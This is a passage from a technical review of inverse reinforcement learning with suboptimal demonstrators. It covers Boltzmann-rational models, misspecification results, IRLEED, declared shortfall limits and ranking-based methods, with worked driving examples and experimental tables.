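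The second proposition applies to the Boltzmann model. There is one state, in which the first action earns a positive reward θ and the second earns 0. A rational demonstrator always takes the first, while a Boltzmann-rational one takes it with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\theta}},$$

which is different for every θ. The policy therefore identifies θ exactly.

Two qualifications apply to learned rewards. First, the proof uses the demonstrator's exact policy, which would take unlimited recordings to determine. At β = 1, a demonstrator makes the wrong choice about 4.5 times in 100,000 if θ is 10 and 1.7 times if θ is 11, so telling the two apart takes an enormous number of recordings. Second, every positive θ ranks the policies in this task identically, so knowing θ makes no difference to a learner in the same task. In a further proof, Chan and colleagues changed the transition probabilities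 so that the best action does depend on θ. In that case, the learner can get the information it needs from the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's behaviour but not from the rational demonstrator's.

### Short-sighted drivers

The driving experiment is closer to a practical task. A simulated driver tried to merge into the right lane, where two cars were moving at a speed of 0.8, while keeping its own speed at 1.2. Chan and colleagues considered four rewards, which differed only in how heavily they penalised departures from 1.2. The driver planned a few steps ahead, carried out the first step, then planned again. The inference method was given the number of steps the driver looked ahead.

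| Planning horizon | Log loss, Bayesian IRL | Similarity to true weights (1 = same direction) | Normalised return using recovered weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

With four equally likely candidate rewards, the log loss before any data is ln 4, or 1.386. It stayed close to that for the driver with a horizon of 7, who revealed almost nothing because all four rewards produced much the same merge between the two cars. With a horizon of 3 or 5, a driver who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake the car in front. At a horizon of 3, the log loss fell to about what it would be if the recordings had narrowed the four candidates to two equally likely ones.

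The last two columns come from a different method, which estimates a single set of weights. Shorter horizons again gave better weights. A horizon of 3 gave more accurate weights than a horizon of 5, but 5 gave the highest return. The researchers started this method's search at the true weights to keep it from getting stuck at a poor solution, which would not be possible in practice. They tested the method with only one true reward.

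### When the model of the mistakes is wrong

In all of these results, the algorithm knew how the demonstrator planned. Chan and colleagues also ran the inference on demonstrators with the other biases while making the standard assumption that they were Boltzmann-rational, with β = 10. The harm from this wrong assumption was far greater than the differences between correctly modelled biases. In some cases the result was worse than ignoring the demonstrations and keeping the prior, the probabilities assigned to the rewards before seeing any data. The wrong model was also very harmful in the driving task.

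In one of their grid examples, a demonstrator who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because the other one is farther away than that. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would take that path only if the nearby reward were not much smaller than the distant one. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality therefore infers that the distant reward isn't worth much more, even if it is.

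More recordings make this worse. Suppose a driver with β = 1 underestimates the danger of ice and chooses as though its weight were −2. The driver then sees the ice shortcut as having a return of 0 and takes it on 19 per cent of trips. An algorithm that assumes the driver judges ice correctly will estimate the weight as −2 and, after 10,000 trips, report a typical error of only 0.026. An engineer who initially thought any weight from −10 to 0 was plausible would have been uncertain, but would not have ruled out the true weight of −5.

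Log loss penalises such misplaced confidence heavily. If the algorithm gives the true reward a probability of one in 1,000, its log loss is 6.9, compared with 4.16 for giving 64 candidates equal probability.

An approximately correct model of the demonstrator's bias was often much better than the Boltzmann assumption. In many cases it was enough to know the type of bias and guess its strength. Chan and colleagues also swapped two forms of short-sightedness, assuming a low discount factor when the demonstrator had a short horizon, and the reverse. Both incorrect models still led to better inference than assuming Boltzmann rationality.

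These experiments show that imperfect behaviour can contain information about the reward that optimal behaviour lacks, but that an algorithm with the wrong model of the demonstrator can infer the wrong reward from the same behaviour with high confidence. They varied the bias of one demonstrator at a time and did not test sets of mixed quality, so they do not show that adding poor demonstrations to good ones improves a learned reward.

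### Which wrong assumptions are harmless?

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which mismatches between the assumed and actual demonstrator still allow a correct reward to be learned from unlimited data. They used two standards of correctness. The stricter one requires the learned reward to rank all policies as the true reward does, while the looser one requires only that the two rewards have the same optimal policies.

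By the stricter standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong β, which merely rescales the learned reward, and maximum-entropy IRL tolerates only a wrong setting for how strongly it favours randomness. By the looser standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates any demonstrator who has some chance of taking every action and takes the best actions most often. The driver who makes random choices on 8 per cent of trips meets this condition, which is why the algorithm ranked the road first even though it did not recover the order of the other options. The assumption of exact optimality tolerates no mismatch by either standard.

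An algorithm can compensate for a wrong β by rescaling the learned reward, but only if it can use any scale. If it has to select from a fixed list of rewards or is biased towards rewards of a certain size, a wrong β can make it select one with different priorities. Overestimating β can therefore be dangerous, as found earlier, even though a wrong β is harmless when the scale is unrestricted.

The result also assumes a single β for all of the behaviour. Suppose an algorithm pools the 500 choices at β = 5 with the 500 at β = 1 and treats them as one driver's. With enough data in those proportions, it infers weights in the ratio 1 : −1.8 : −3.6, but the true ratio is 1 : −2 : −5. No choice of β can correct this, because changing β multiplies all three weights by the same number.

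The learned reward ranks the four options correctly, so the error has no effect until a new option appears. If an ice route with progress of 4.5 opens and the road closes, the new route's true return is 4.5 − 5 = −0.5, but its learned return is about 0.9 on the same scale, so the learner takes it when it should stay put. The careless drivers provided the evidence about ice, but the algorithm estimated its penalty incorrectly because it pooled them with the careful drivers.

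Other small mismatches can be more serious. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the error in the learned reward with a STARC distance, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0 when two rewards rank policies identically. An algorithm that assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor or slightly wrong dynamics cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5, which is very large.

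Potential shaping explains the result for the discount factor. The shaping terms cancel only for the discount factor they were built with. Suppose one state has a potential of 1,000 and the terms use a factor of 0.90. An algorithm that assumes 0.90 treats the shaped and unshaped rewards as equivalent. But for a demonstrator with a factor of 0.91, the terms leave a difference of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 each time the demonstrator enters that state. The potential can be arbitrarily large, so any error in the discount factor, however small, can make this difference large.

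A third result covers small errors in the observed policy, which are unavoidable with finite data. For any model in which the policy varies smoothly with the reward, including the Boltzmann model, an arbitrarily small change in the policy can correspond to a nearly complete reversal of the reward. For instance, a tiny reward and its negative both produce almost random behaviour. This corresponds to the low-β end of the information table, where choices barely depend on the reward, so a slight disturbance can reverse the inferred reward.

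These worst-case results prove that some true reward exists for which the error is large, but the potentials required may be implausible in a real task. Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the set of possible rewards could rule out these cases. They still conclude that engineers should use IRL cautiously when the aim is to learn what someone wants.

### Estimating skill along with the reward

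One way to avoid pooling different demonstrators is to estimate both the reward and each demonstrator's skill from the same recordings. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) introduced a method for this called IRLEED. It requires a record of who produced each recording, but not of how skilled they are.

The method allows for two kinds of imperfection. A demonstrator may misjudge the reward, which IRLEED represents by adding a personal bias ε_i to the true weights. A demonstrator may also choose inconsistently, which it represents by a personal β_i. The probability of an action is then

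$$\pi_i(a \mid s) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta_i\, Q_{w+\varepsilon_i}(s,a)\big),$$

where Q is the action's value under the demonstrator's biased reward, calculated as in maximum-entropy IRL. The driver who underestimates ice has a bias of +3 on its weight. A driver who knows the danger but steers carelessly has no bias and a low β.

IRLEED looks for the shared weights, biases and βs that make all the recordings most probable. The update to the shared weights is the maximum-entropy update summed over the demonstrators, with each demonstrator i weighted by β_i:

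$$\sum_i \beta_i\,\big(\mu(D_i) - \mu(\pi_i)\big).$$

For one-step choices, this is the slope from the Fisher calculation, summed over the data. Recordings from a demonstrator with a low β have less influence per unit of difference, but they still count.

Standard maximum-entropy IRL matches the average features of all the demonstrations, so its policy earns only their average true return. IRLEED can do better because it models the demonstrators' mistakes separately from the reward.

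The method cannot always separate shared weights from personal biases. The likelihood depends only on their sum, so adding 1 to the shared weight on ice and subtracting 1 from everyone's bias on ice leaves it unchanged. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that they cannot guarantee recovery of the true reward. Their version for neural networks penalises large biases. If three drivers act as though the ice weight were −2, −5 and −8, this penalty favours a shared weight of −5. If all three act as though it were −2, the penalty favours −2, whatever the true weight is.

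Their first experiment used a small grid with five demonstrators, each supplying 40 trajectories. It covered 121 combinations of bias and inconsistency, with 100 random seeds for each. Policies from IRLEED earned 30.3 per cent more on average than policies from maximum-entropy IRL. The gain was largest for demonstrators who misjudged the reward but acted on it consistently. In one case, biased demonstrators visited a corner of the grid too often, so maximum-entropy IRL overvalued that corner. IRLEED largely corrected the error. The conditions favoured IRLEED, because the researchers generated the behaviour from its own formula and drew the biases so that they averaged zero.

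IRLEED outperformed inverse soft-Q learning, a method that learns a single function to represent both the reward and the policy, in two simulated control tasks with three biased and inconsistent demonstrators. IRLEED's policies earned 1.55 times as much reward as the best demonstrator when balancing a pole and 1.28 times as much when landing a spacecraft, compared with 0.97 and 0.68 times for inverse soft-Q learning. But the best demonstrator in those sets was poor. In the pole task it earned 260, so IRLEED reached only about 400, whereas a near-optimal demonstrator earned 500.

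The Atari experiments give the most direct evidence for adding imperfect data. In each of two games, Beliaev and Pedarsani combined recordings from a trained expert program with recordings of skilled human players. The human recordings came from screenshots whose colours and timing did not match the simulator, and methods trained on them alone did badly.

| Game and method | Expert program only | Human players only | Both |
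|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders, inverse soft-Q learning | 754 | 179 | 755 |
| Space Invaders, IRLEED | 768 | 123 | 910 |
| Q\*bert, inverse soft-Q learning | 8,092 | 809 | 8,182 |
| Q\*bert, IRLEED | 8,049 | 1,087 | 9,336 |

Adding the human data raised the scores of IRLEED, which modelled the source of those data separately, by 18 and 16 per cent, but barely changed those of the other method, which did not. The comparison does not isolate the effect of skill, because the human data were also recorded differently and increased the total amount of data.

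A simulated hopping robot gave the opposite result. The demonstrations were one trajectory from each of three policies, with returns of 3,457, 2,121 and 216. IRLEED did better than inverse soft-Q learning when trained on all three trajectories, but using all three still led to worse policies than using the expert trajectory alone.

Beliaev and Pedarsani examined the learned rewards only in the grid experiments. In the other experiments, they scored the policies that the methods produced during training and did not run a relearning test. The higher Atari scores therefore show better imitation from mixed data, but not whether a new learner could use the reward.

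### Learning the bias itself

IRLEED still assumes a particular formula for mistakes. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to use a neural network to learn the whole planning process that turns a reward into behaviour.

Even unlimited observations of behaviour cannot identify the reward on their own. Shah and colleagues explain that any reward fits any behaviour if the planning process can be arbitrary. For example, a driver who always takes the road could be maximising the true reward or minimising its negative. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks, and also assumed either that the true reward is known for some of the tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

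They tested 12 simulated demonstrators on 14-by-14 grids. Six chose the action that seemed best to them, and the other six planned in the same ways but chose noisily. The network learned the planning process from 7,000 policies with known rewards, and the method then inferred the rewards for another 1,000. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. The table gives the true reward earned by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

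| Actual demonstrator | Assumed optimal | Assumed Boltzmann-rational | Planning learned from known rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 |
| Short-sighted | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 |
| Boltzmann-rational | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 |
| Noisy, and fails to foresee temptation | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 |
| Noisy and overconfident | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 |

Assuming optimality was nearly useless for some noisy demonstrators, which fits Skalse and Abate's conclusion that this assumption tolerates no mismatch with the demonstrator's actual behaviour. Learning how the demonstrator plans worked best on average, but it did worse than the Boltzmann assumption for the noisy, overconfident demonstrator.

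The network was a source of error. For an optimal demonstrator, replacing it with an exact planning calculation raised the score from about 87 to 98.1 per cent. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from using a network was much larger than the gain from learning the bias. Their full results are more favourable to learning, because the same exact calculation scored only 8.7 per cent for the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator and averaged 71.9 per cent over all 12 demonstrators, well below the learned planner's 89.5. An exact calculation is better only if its assumptions about the demonstrator are close enough to the truth.

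When no true rewards were available, the network scored 85 to 86 per cent on average if it was first trained on simulated optimal behaviour, and between −4 and 3 per cent if it was not. Some outside information about the demonstrators' competence was therefore essential. Other forms of this information include bounds on their skill that can be used without a model of the noise.

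## Can demonstrators of differing skill determine the reward when none of them is optimal?

Demonstrators who all fall short of the best policy can still reveal which policy is best, but only if they fall short in different ways and the engineer knows roughly how far short each one falls. The same information doesn't show how bad the worst options are.

The methods in this section use an upper limit on each demonstrator's shortfall, which the engineer specifies, instead of a formula for how people make mistakes. The shortfall is the highest attainable return minus the demonstrator's own return. For example, a racing team may be sure that none of its junior drivers loses more than three seconds a lap, even though it may not know why they lose time.

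### Weaker demonstrators alongside an optimal one

Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) start with one optimal demonstrator and add weaker ones in *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the published version of *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*. For each weaker demonstrator i, the engineer declares a limit ξ_i on the shortfall, which applies from every starting state. A reward is feasible if it makes the optimal demonstrator's policy optimal and keeps every weaker demonstrator's shortfall within the declared limit.

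The simplest example has two states. Two actions lead from the first state to the second, where every demonstrator behaves the same way. The optimal demonstrator takes the first action, so that action's reward r₁ must be at least as high as the second action's reward r₂. The weaker demonstrator takes the second action, so its loss, r₁ − r₂, can be at most ξ.

If both rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal demonstrator alone rules out half of all possible pairs. A weaker demonstrator also rules out pairs that make the second action much worse than the first. With ξ = 0.5, it removes a quarter of the pairs left by the optimal demonstrator, and with ξ = 0.1, it removes 81 per cent of them. Pairs that make the two actions equally good always remain.

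In longer tasks, the limit applies to ζ(s, a), the amount by which an action that the optimal demonstrator never takes falls short of the best one. A weaker demonstrator's shortfall is the sum of these amounts along its path:

$$\sum_{s} N_i(s) \sum_{a} \pi_i(a \mid s)\,\zeta(s,a) \;\le\; \xi_i$$

Here N_i(s) is the discounted number of times demonstrator i visits state s from a given start, and the inner sum covers only the actions that the optimal demonstrator never takes. Each starting state gives one such inequality, and all of them are linear in ζ, so a computer can check them quickly.

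Every term in the sum is non-negative, so no single term can exceed ξ_i. This gives a limit for each action:

$$\zeta(s,a) \;\le\; \frac{\xi_i}{N_i(s)\,\pi_i(a \mid s)}$$

If the weaker demonstrator always takes action a in state s, then ζ(s, a) is at most ξ_i. If it takes the action on only 5 per cent of visits and never returns to the state, ζ(s, a) is at most 20ξ_i. With ξ_i = 0.5, this second limit is 10, which excludes nothing if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, because no return can then exceed 10.

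A weaker demonstrator therefore helps most when it acts differently from the optimal one but performs almost as well. A demonstrator that copies the optimal one adds nothing, because the inequality then has no terms.

If the engineer instead knows that a demonstrator's shortfall is at least ξ, the inequality reverses, and very poor demonstrators help most because they show that certain actions must be bad. Poiani and colleagues also consider a shortfall known to be exactly ξ from every state. If both demonstrators act deterministically and choose different actions in every state, ζ must equal (1 − γ)ξ for every action the weaker one takes. If they choose the same action in even one state, no reward can make the shortfall exactly ξ from every state.

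### Where the limits come from and what they cost

An engineer may be able to derive a limit without knowing the reward. Suppose the weaker demonstrator pursues the same reward but plans with a discount factor γ′ instead of γ. Poiani and colleagues show that the shortfall is then at most

$$\frac{2\,|\gamma - \gamma'|}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma')}.$$

With γ = 0.9, this limit is about 1.8 for a demonstrator who uses a discount factor of 0.89 and 6.7 for one who uses 0.85. For one who uses 0.8, it is 10, the highest possible return, so it excludes nothing. A similar formula applies to a demonstrator who plans with a wrong model of where actions lead. At γ = 0.9, that limit becomes useless once the model assigns about 3 per cent of the probability to the wrong outcomes.

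They also derive a limit from how closely the weaker demonstrator's policy resembles the optimal one, but it holds for every possible reward and so cannot rule any out. A useful limit needs some knowledge about the demonstrator beyond the recorded behaviour.

Poiani and colleagues ran a small test on a forest-management problem with ten states and two actions. They took weaker demonstrators from successive rounds of a planning algorithm and calculated each one's limit from the true reward. The largest possible ζ fell well below 10 for many state-action pairs. They did not train a learner, so the test shows only that the feasible set shrinks.

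Weaker demonstrators also require extra data. The analysis assumes that the algorithm can query any state-action pair, see where the action leads and see what every demonstrator would do in that state. Even then, finding the feasible set takes at least as many queries in the worst case as with the optimal demonstrator alone. When the limits are small, some problems need a further number of queries on the order of

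$$\frac{(\xi/\pi_{\min})^2\, S \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2\, \pi_{\min}},$$

where ξ is the largest declared limit, S is the number of states, ε is the accuracy required and δ is the permitted probability of failure. The lowest probability with which a weaker demonstrator takes any action it ever takes is π_min. For a fixed ξ, halving π_min makes this term eight times as large, because the limit on ζ divides by a probability that is hard to estimate when it is small.

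Recorded data are even harder to use because the algorithm can't choose which states they cover. Poiani and colleagues leave that case to future work.

### Removing the optimal demonstrator

Kim and colleagues, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, keep the declared limits but do not require an optimal demonstrator. Their feasible set contains every reward that satisfies all the limits at once:

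$$\mathcal{R}(D) = \Big\{ r : \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{d_k}[r] \le \xi_k \text{ for every demonstrator } k \Big\}$$

Here d_k is the occupancy measure of demonstrator k. The shortfall is now an average per unit of discounted time, measured from the task's usual starting states. The rewards must be non-negative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs. Without a fixed scale, a limit on the shortfall would be meaningless because doubling every reward doubles every shortfall.

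Each demonstrator defines a set of acceptable rewards, and R(D) is the intersection of those sets, so adding a demonstrator can never enlarge R(D). If every declared limit is correct, R(D) contains the true reward.

A new demonstrator removes at least one reward exactly when its shortfall under some reward still in the set exceeds its declared limit. Kim and colleagues also give a simpler condition that depends on coverage. Suppose the earlier demonstrators together visited Z state-action pairs, and the new one spends a share α of its time on other pairs. The new demonstrator is certain to remove at least one reward if its declared limit is below α/Z.

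The proof uses a reward of 1/Z for each pair already visited and 0 for all others. The earlier demonstrators are all optimal under this reward, so it belongs to the set. The new demonstrator loses α/Z under it, so a declared limit below α/Z excludes this reward. If each visited pair earned 1 instead of 1/Z, the limit would have to be below α. With that scaling, a demonstrator who spends 20 per cent of the time on new pairs yet loses less than 0.2 shows that the pairs already visited are not the only good ones.

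### Two guarantees about the best policy

Kim and colleagues measure how wrong the remaining rewards can be by how far the truly best policy π\* falls short of the highest return under each one. Below, "mismatch" means the largest such shortfall. When the mismatch is zero, π\* is optimal under every remaining reward.

One of their guarantees depends on how close the demonstrators are to π\*:

$$\text{mismatch} \;\le\; \min\big( \lVert \bar d - d_{\pi^*} \rVert_1 + \bar\xi \big)$$

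The minimum is over all weighted averages of the demonstrators, where d̄ is the average of their occupancy measures and ξ̄ is the average of their declared limits. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences in time shares, which is 0 for identical behaviour and 2 for no overlap. If a demonstrator spends 5 per cent of the time in pairs that π\* never visits, and otherwise matches it, its distance from π\* is 0.1. If its declared limit is 0.02, the mismatch is at most 0.12.

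This follows because the average demonstrator's return is within ξ̄ of the best return under every reward in the set, and policies with similar occupancy measures earn similar returns. The guarantee is of little use when all the demonstrators behave very differently from π\*.

The other guarantee covers that case. Take a wrong reward under which π\* falls short by more than δ. For any demonstrator k, the shortfall under this reward has two parts:

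$$\text{shortfall of } k = \text{shortfall of } \pi^* + \text{lead of } \pi^* \text{ over } k$$

Suppose k's shortfall is within δ of its declared limit, ξ_k, under a reward for which π\* is optimal, such as the true reward. If the wrong reward gives π\* a bigger lead over k than this reward does, that lead is more than ξ_k − δ. If π\* also falls short of optimal by more than δ under the wrong reward, k's total shortfall exceeds ξ_k, so the wrong reward violates k's limit and is excluded from the set.

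If every such wrong reward is ruled out in this way by at least one demonstrator, the mismatch is at most δ. No demonstrator has to be good at the task, but the demonstrators must be varied enough to expose every serious error, and their declared limits must be close to their true shortfalls. Kim and colleagues prove that a finite number of demonstrators is enough if suitable ones exist, but they do not say how many.

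### The four routes without an optimal driver

The driving example illustrates this with three poor drivers. Fixing the progress weight at 1 sets the scale, so taking the road has a return of 1 and staying put has a return of 0 under every candidate reward. Suppose each driver's declared limit equals their true shortfall.

| Driver | Behaviour | Declared limit | Consequence for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
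| Hesitant | Takes the road on 1 trip in 4, otherwise stays put | 0.75 | Grass at most −0.5, ice at most −1 |
| Grass | Always takes the grass shortcut | 1.5 | Grass at least −2 |
| Ice | Always takes the ice shortcut | 4 | Ice at least −5 |

The hesitant driver earns 0.25 on average. With a limit of 0.75 on the driver's shortfall, no option can return more than 1, so the road must be optimal. The closeness guarantee would not have helped, because this driver's occupancy measure is 1.5 away from that of the best policy. If the engineer had declared a limit of 0.95, the other options could return up to 1.2, and the mismatch would be 0.2, the amount by which the declared limit exceeds the true shortfall.

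The other two drivers alone could not have established this. Their limits allow weights such as (1, 0, −3), under which the grass shortcut returns 1.5, more than the road.

The three poor drivers limit how large the penalties can be. The grass shortcut returns 1.5 + w₂, which can be at most 1.5 below the road's return of 1, so w₂ is at least −2. The ice shortcut returns 2 + w₃, which can be at most 4 below the road's return, so w₃ is at least −5. Together, the three poor drivers leave fewer possible weights than an optimal driver alone, who sets no lower limit on either weight.

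But the weights (1, −2, −1.2) satisfy every limit. They give the ice shortcut a return of 0.8, so a learner trained on them crosses the ice when the road closes, as in the earlier example.

The ice driver's limit can exclude only exaggerated ice penalties, those with weights below −5. Such weights would do harm only if crossing the ice became worthwhile. The hesitant driver's limit excludes penalties so mild that the ice shortcut would beat the road, but it keeps weights that send the learner onto the ice once the road closes. Excluding those weights requires evidence that some driver is bad.

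### Evidence that a demonstrator is bad

Kim and colleagues let the engineer supply such evidence as a minimum performance gap between two demonstrators. Suppose the engineer knows that the hesitant driver outperforms the ice driver by at least 3 (the true gap is 3.25). Then 0.25 − (2 + w₃) must be at least 3, so w₃ is at most −4.75. Combined with the ice driver's upper limit, this puts the weight between −5 and −4.75. Any minimum gap above 0.25 would show that the ice is worse than staying put.

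Gaps between demonstrators also add up. If one demonstrator beats a second by at least 1, and the second beats a third by at least 2, the best and worst policies must differ by at least 3 under every remaining reward. This excludes the constant reward, which satisfies any set of upper limits because it makes every policy optimal.

Without performance gaps, the constant reward stays in the set, so the method needs a rule for choosing a more useful reward. Kim and colleagues pick the reward that most favours the demonstrators' average behaviour over a baseline policy that the engineer knows or assumes to be much worse. If there is no natural baseline, they suggest a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random.

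That suggestion fails with the three poor drivers because they do worse than the baseline. Their average true return is −1.08, while a driver who picks among the four options at random averages −0.63. The rule then selects the weights (1, −0.5, −1), which make the road and both shortcuts equally good, so a learner might cross the ice even when the road is open. If the engineer instead uses the ice driver's policy as the baseline, that choice supplies the missing evidence that ice is bad, and the rule selects (1, −0.5, −5), which is right about ice but still wrong about grass.

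Another option is a coverage penalty of strength δ, which makes state-action pairs that no demonstrator visited less attractive. Any policy that spends a share m of its time on such pairs then falls short by at least δm minus the smallest declared limit. With δ = 0.5 and a smallest limit of 0.1, a policy that spends 60 per cent of its time on them falls short by at least 0.2.

The penalty treats every unvisited option as bad, even a harmless bypass, and stops applying to an option once a demonstrator visits it. Suppose only the hesitant driver and the grass driver have supplied recordings, and δ is 1.5. The ice shortcut can return at most −0.5, so the learner prefers staying put. Adding the ice driver removes the penalty from the shortcut, so its return can be as high as 1. With this penalty, adding a demonstrator no longer always shrinks the set, and adding a bad one can make the learned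 reward more dangerous.

### Why a crowd of poor demonstrators misleads maximum-entropy IRL

Maximum-entropy IRL combines everyone's choices into one likelihood, so many poor demonstrators can outweigh a good one. Suppose one demonstrator picks the better of two actions 99 per cent of the time, while nine others always pick the worse one. The better action then makes up 9.9 per cent of all choices, so an algorithm that assumes the same β for everyone gives it the lower reward.

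Declaring a limit on each demonstrator's shortfall prevents this. With rewards between 0 and 1, the good demonstrator's limit is 0.01, which alone excludes every reward that favours the worse action by more than about 0.01, however many poor demonstrators there are. The poor demonstrators' limits are 1, so they don't exclude any rewards.

Kim and colleagues prove that maximum-entropy IRL can fail in this way even if each demonstrator's β depends on the declared limit. Giving the poor demonstrators a lower β only means that it takes more of them to mislead the algorithm. They construct a similar counterexample for methods that learn from ranked demonstrations.

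### Tests on a grid and a language model

Kim and colleagues tested their method on a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that can each carry the agent from an entrance to an exit elsewhere. The best policy acts correctly at every entrance. In one experiment, each demonstrator knew about a different single portal and acted as if the others did not exist, so adding demonstrators increased coverage but not skill. In the other experiment, the first demonstrator knew about one portal, the second knew about two, and so on up to 20.

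Each demonstrator supplied 100 trajectories of 40 steps. The researchers gave the method the same limit of 0.1 for every demonstrator, so it had no information about which demonstrators were better. For comparison, they ran maximum-entropy IRL with β = 1 for all demonstrators. The table shows how far the truly best policy fell short under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
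|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed skill, growing coverage | Declared limits | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Fixed skill, growing coverage | Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| Growing skill and coverage | Declared limits | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Growing skill and coverage | Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.594 | 0.330 |

Only the fixed-skill experiment tests learning without an optimal demonstrator, because in the other experiment the twentieth demonstrator knows every portal and is optimal. With fixed skill, the declared limits cut the shortfall by almost 90%. The number of trajectories also grew from 100 to 2,000, but maximum-entropy IRL barely improved with the same extra data.

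The comparison omits methods that estimate each demonstrator's skill, such as Beliaev and Pedarsani's. The measure is also lenient, since a constant reward would score a perfect 0. The selection rule steers away from constant rewards, but the table does not show what true return a new learner would earn.

For larger problems, Kim and colleagues train neural networks and penalise violations of the limits instead of enforcing them exactly. Checking a limit requires the highest return attainable under the learned reward, which depends on all state-action pairs. In training, this can be checked only on recorded pairs, so the limits are weakest where data are missing, and a reward that is far too high there may not be penalised.

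The researchers tested this version on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each task was an arithmetic question that required one to five calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and raising to a power. Five simulated demonstrators each knew one tool and wrote a placeholder for the others. The researchers then checked how often the trained model scored a fully correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name.

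The correct answer won 63.7 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2 per cent with all five. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32.3 per cent, worse than guessing. These results suggest that demonstrators with complementary skills can help even when each one makes many mistakes. But the researchers only scored answers written in advance. They did not train a new model on the learned reward, so the experiment does not show whether such a model would produce wrong answers that score even higher.

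### When the limits are wrong or unknown

All the guarantees assume that the declared limits are true. Suppose the engineer believes that the ice driver falls at most 0.5 short of the best return, when the true figure is 4. The ice shortcut must then return at least 0.5, so the true weight is excluded and every remaining reward makes the ice better than staying put. A limit that is too loose is safer because it keeps the true reward in the set, but it rules out fewer wrong rewards.

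If any reward function is allowed, a constant reward satisfies every limit, so the limits can never contradict one another. An engineer therefore can't detect an overly strict limit by checking whether some reward satisfies them all.

When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and gradually tightening them, while monitoring validation performance and how far the learned reward violates the limits. Judging validation performance requires an independent way to tell good behaviour from bad.

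## What do rankings and failed attempts add?

Unlike perfect demonstrations, a ranking of trajectories from worst to best shows which kinds of bad behaviour are worse than others. It doesn't require an optimal demonstrator or an estimate of how far short each demonstrator falls. But a ranking doesn't show how much worse each trajectory is, and many methods use shortcuts to rank trajectories that can put them in the wrong order.

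### How a ranking trains a reward

Suppose someone ranks trajectory τ_j above trajectory τ_i, and let Ĵ(τ) be the total learned reward along a trajectory. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives the probability of this ranking as

$$P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j) = \frac{e^{\hat J(\tau_j)}}{e^{\hat J(\tau_i)} + e^{\hat J(\tau_j)}}.$$

The Bradley-Terry loss adds up the negative logarithms of these probabilities over all ranked pairs:

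$$L = -\sum_{\tau_i \prec \tau_j} \log P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j)$$

This is the Boltzmann formula for a choice between two options, with β = 1, so only the gap between the two totals matters. A gap of 0 gives a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69. A gap of 3 in favor of the better trajectory lowers the loss to 0.05, while the same gap in favor of the worse one raises it to 3.05. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the current reward orders wrongly. It raises the reward for whatever is more common in the better trajectory and lowers it for whatever is more common in the worse one.

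A single consistent ranking does not determine the size of the gaps between rewards. Widening a correct gap always lowers the loss, so the gaps grow until the engineer stops training or a penalty on large weights stops them. If several people judge the same pair and disagree, the loss is lowest at a finite gap. If three out of four prefer staying put to the grass shortcut, that gap is ln 3, or about 1.1.

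In the example of the driver with four routes, the true ranking is the road, staying put, the grass shortcut and the ice shortcut. A reward agrees with this ranking exactly when

$$w_1 > 0, \qquad w_2 < -1.5\,w_1, \qquad w_3 < w_2 - 0.5\,w_1.$$

The condition on w₂ makes the grass shortcut worse than staying put, and the condition on w₃ makes the ice shortcut worse than the grass. Every reward that satisfies both conditions correctly makes the learner stay put when the road is closed. The weights (1, −4, −1.2), which fit perfect driving but sent the learner over the ice, violate the condition on w₃.

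The ranking still sets no lower limit on the weights for grass and ice. It allows (1, −1.6, −2.2), which gives the grass shortcut a return of −0.1 and the ice shortcut −0.2. If the new ice route from the earlier example opens, with progress of 4.5, its learned return is 2.3, so the learner prefers it to the road and has a regret of 1.5. The ranking guarantees the correct order only among the options it includes.

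Labelling each trip a success or a failure provides less information than ranking the trips. If the road is a success and the other three options are failures, comparing successes with failures only shows that the road is best. A driver who always takes the road provides the same inequalities, except that the labels also rule out ties. Neither shows which option is best when the road closes, because that requires an order among the failures.

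### From labelled failures to T-REX

In 2016, Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson introduced inverse reinforcement learning from failure, an early method that used failed attempts. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, describe it as an extension of maximum-entropy IRL. The policy must match the average features of the successful demonstrations but not those of the failed ones. The method needs each demonstration to be labeled as a success or failure, and the reward must be linear in known features.

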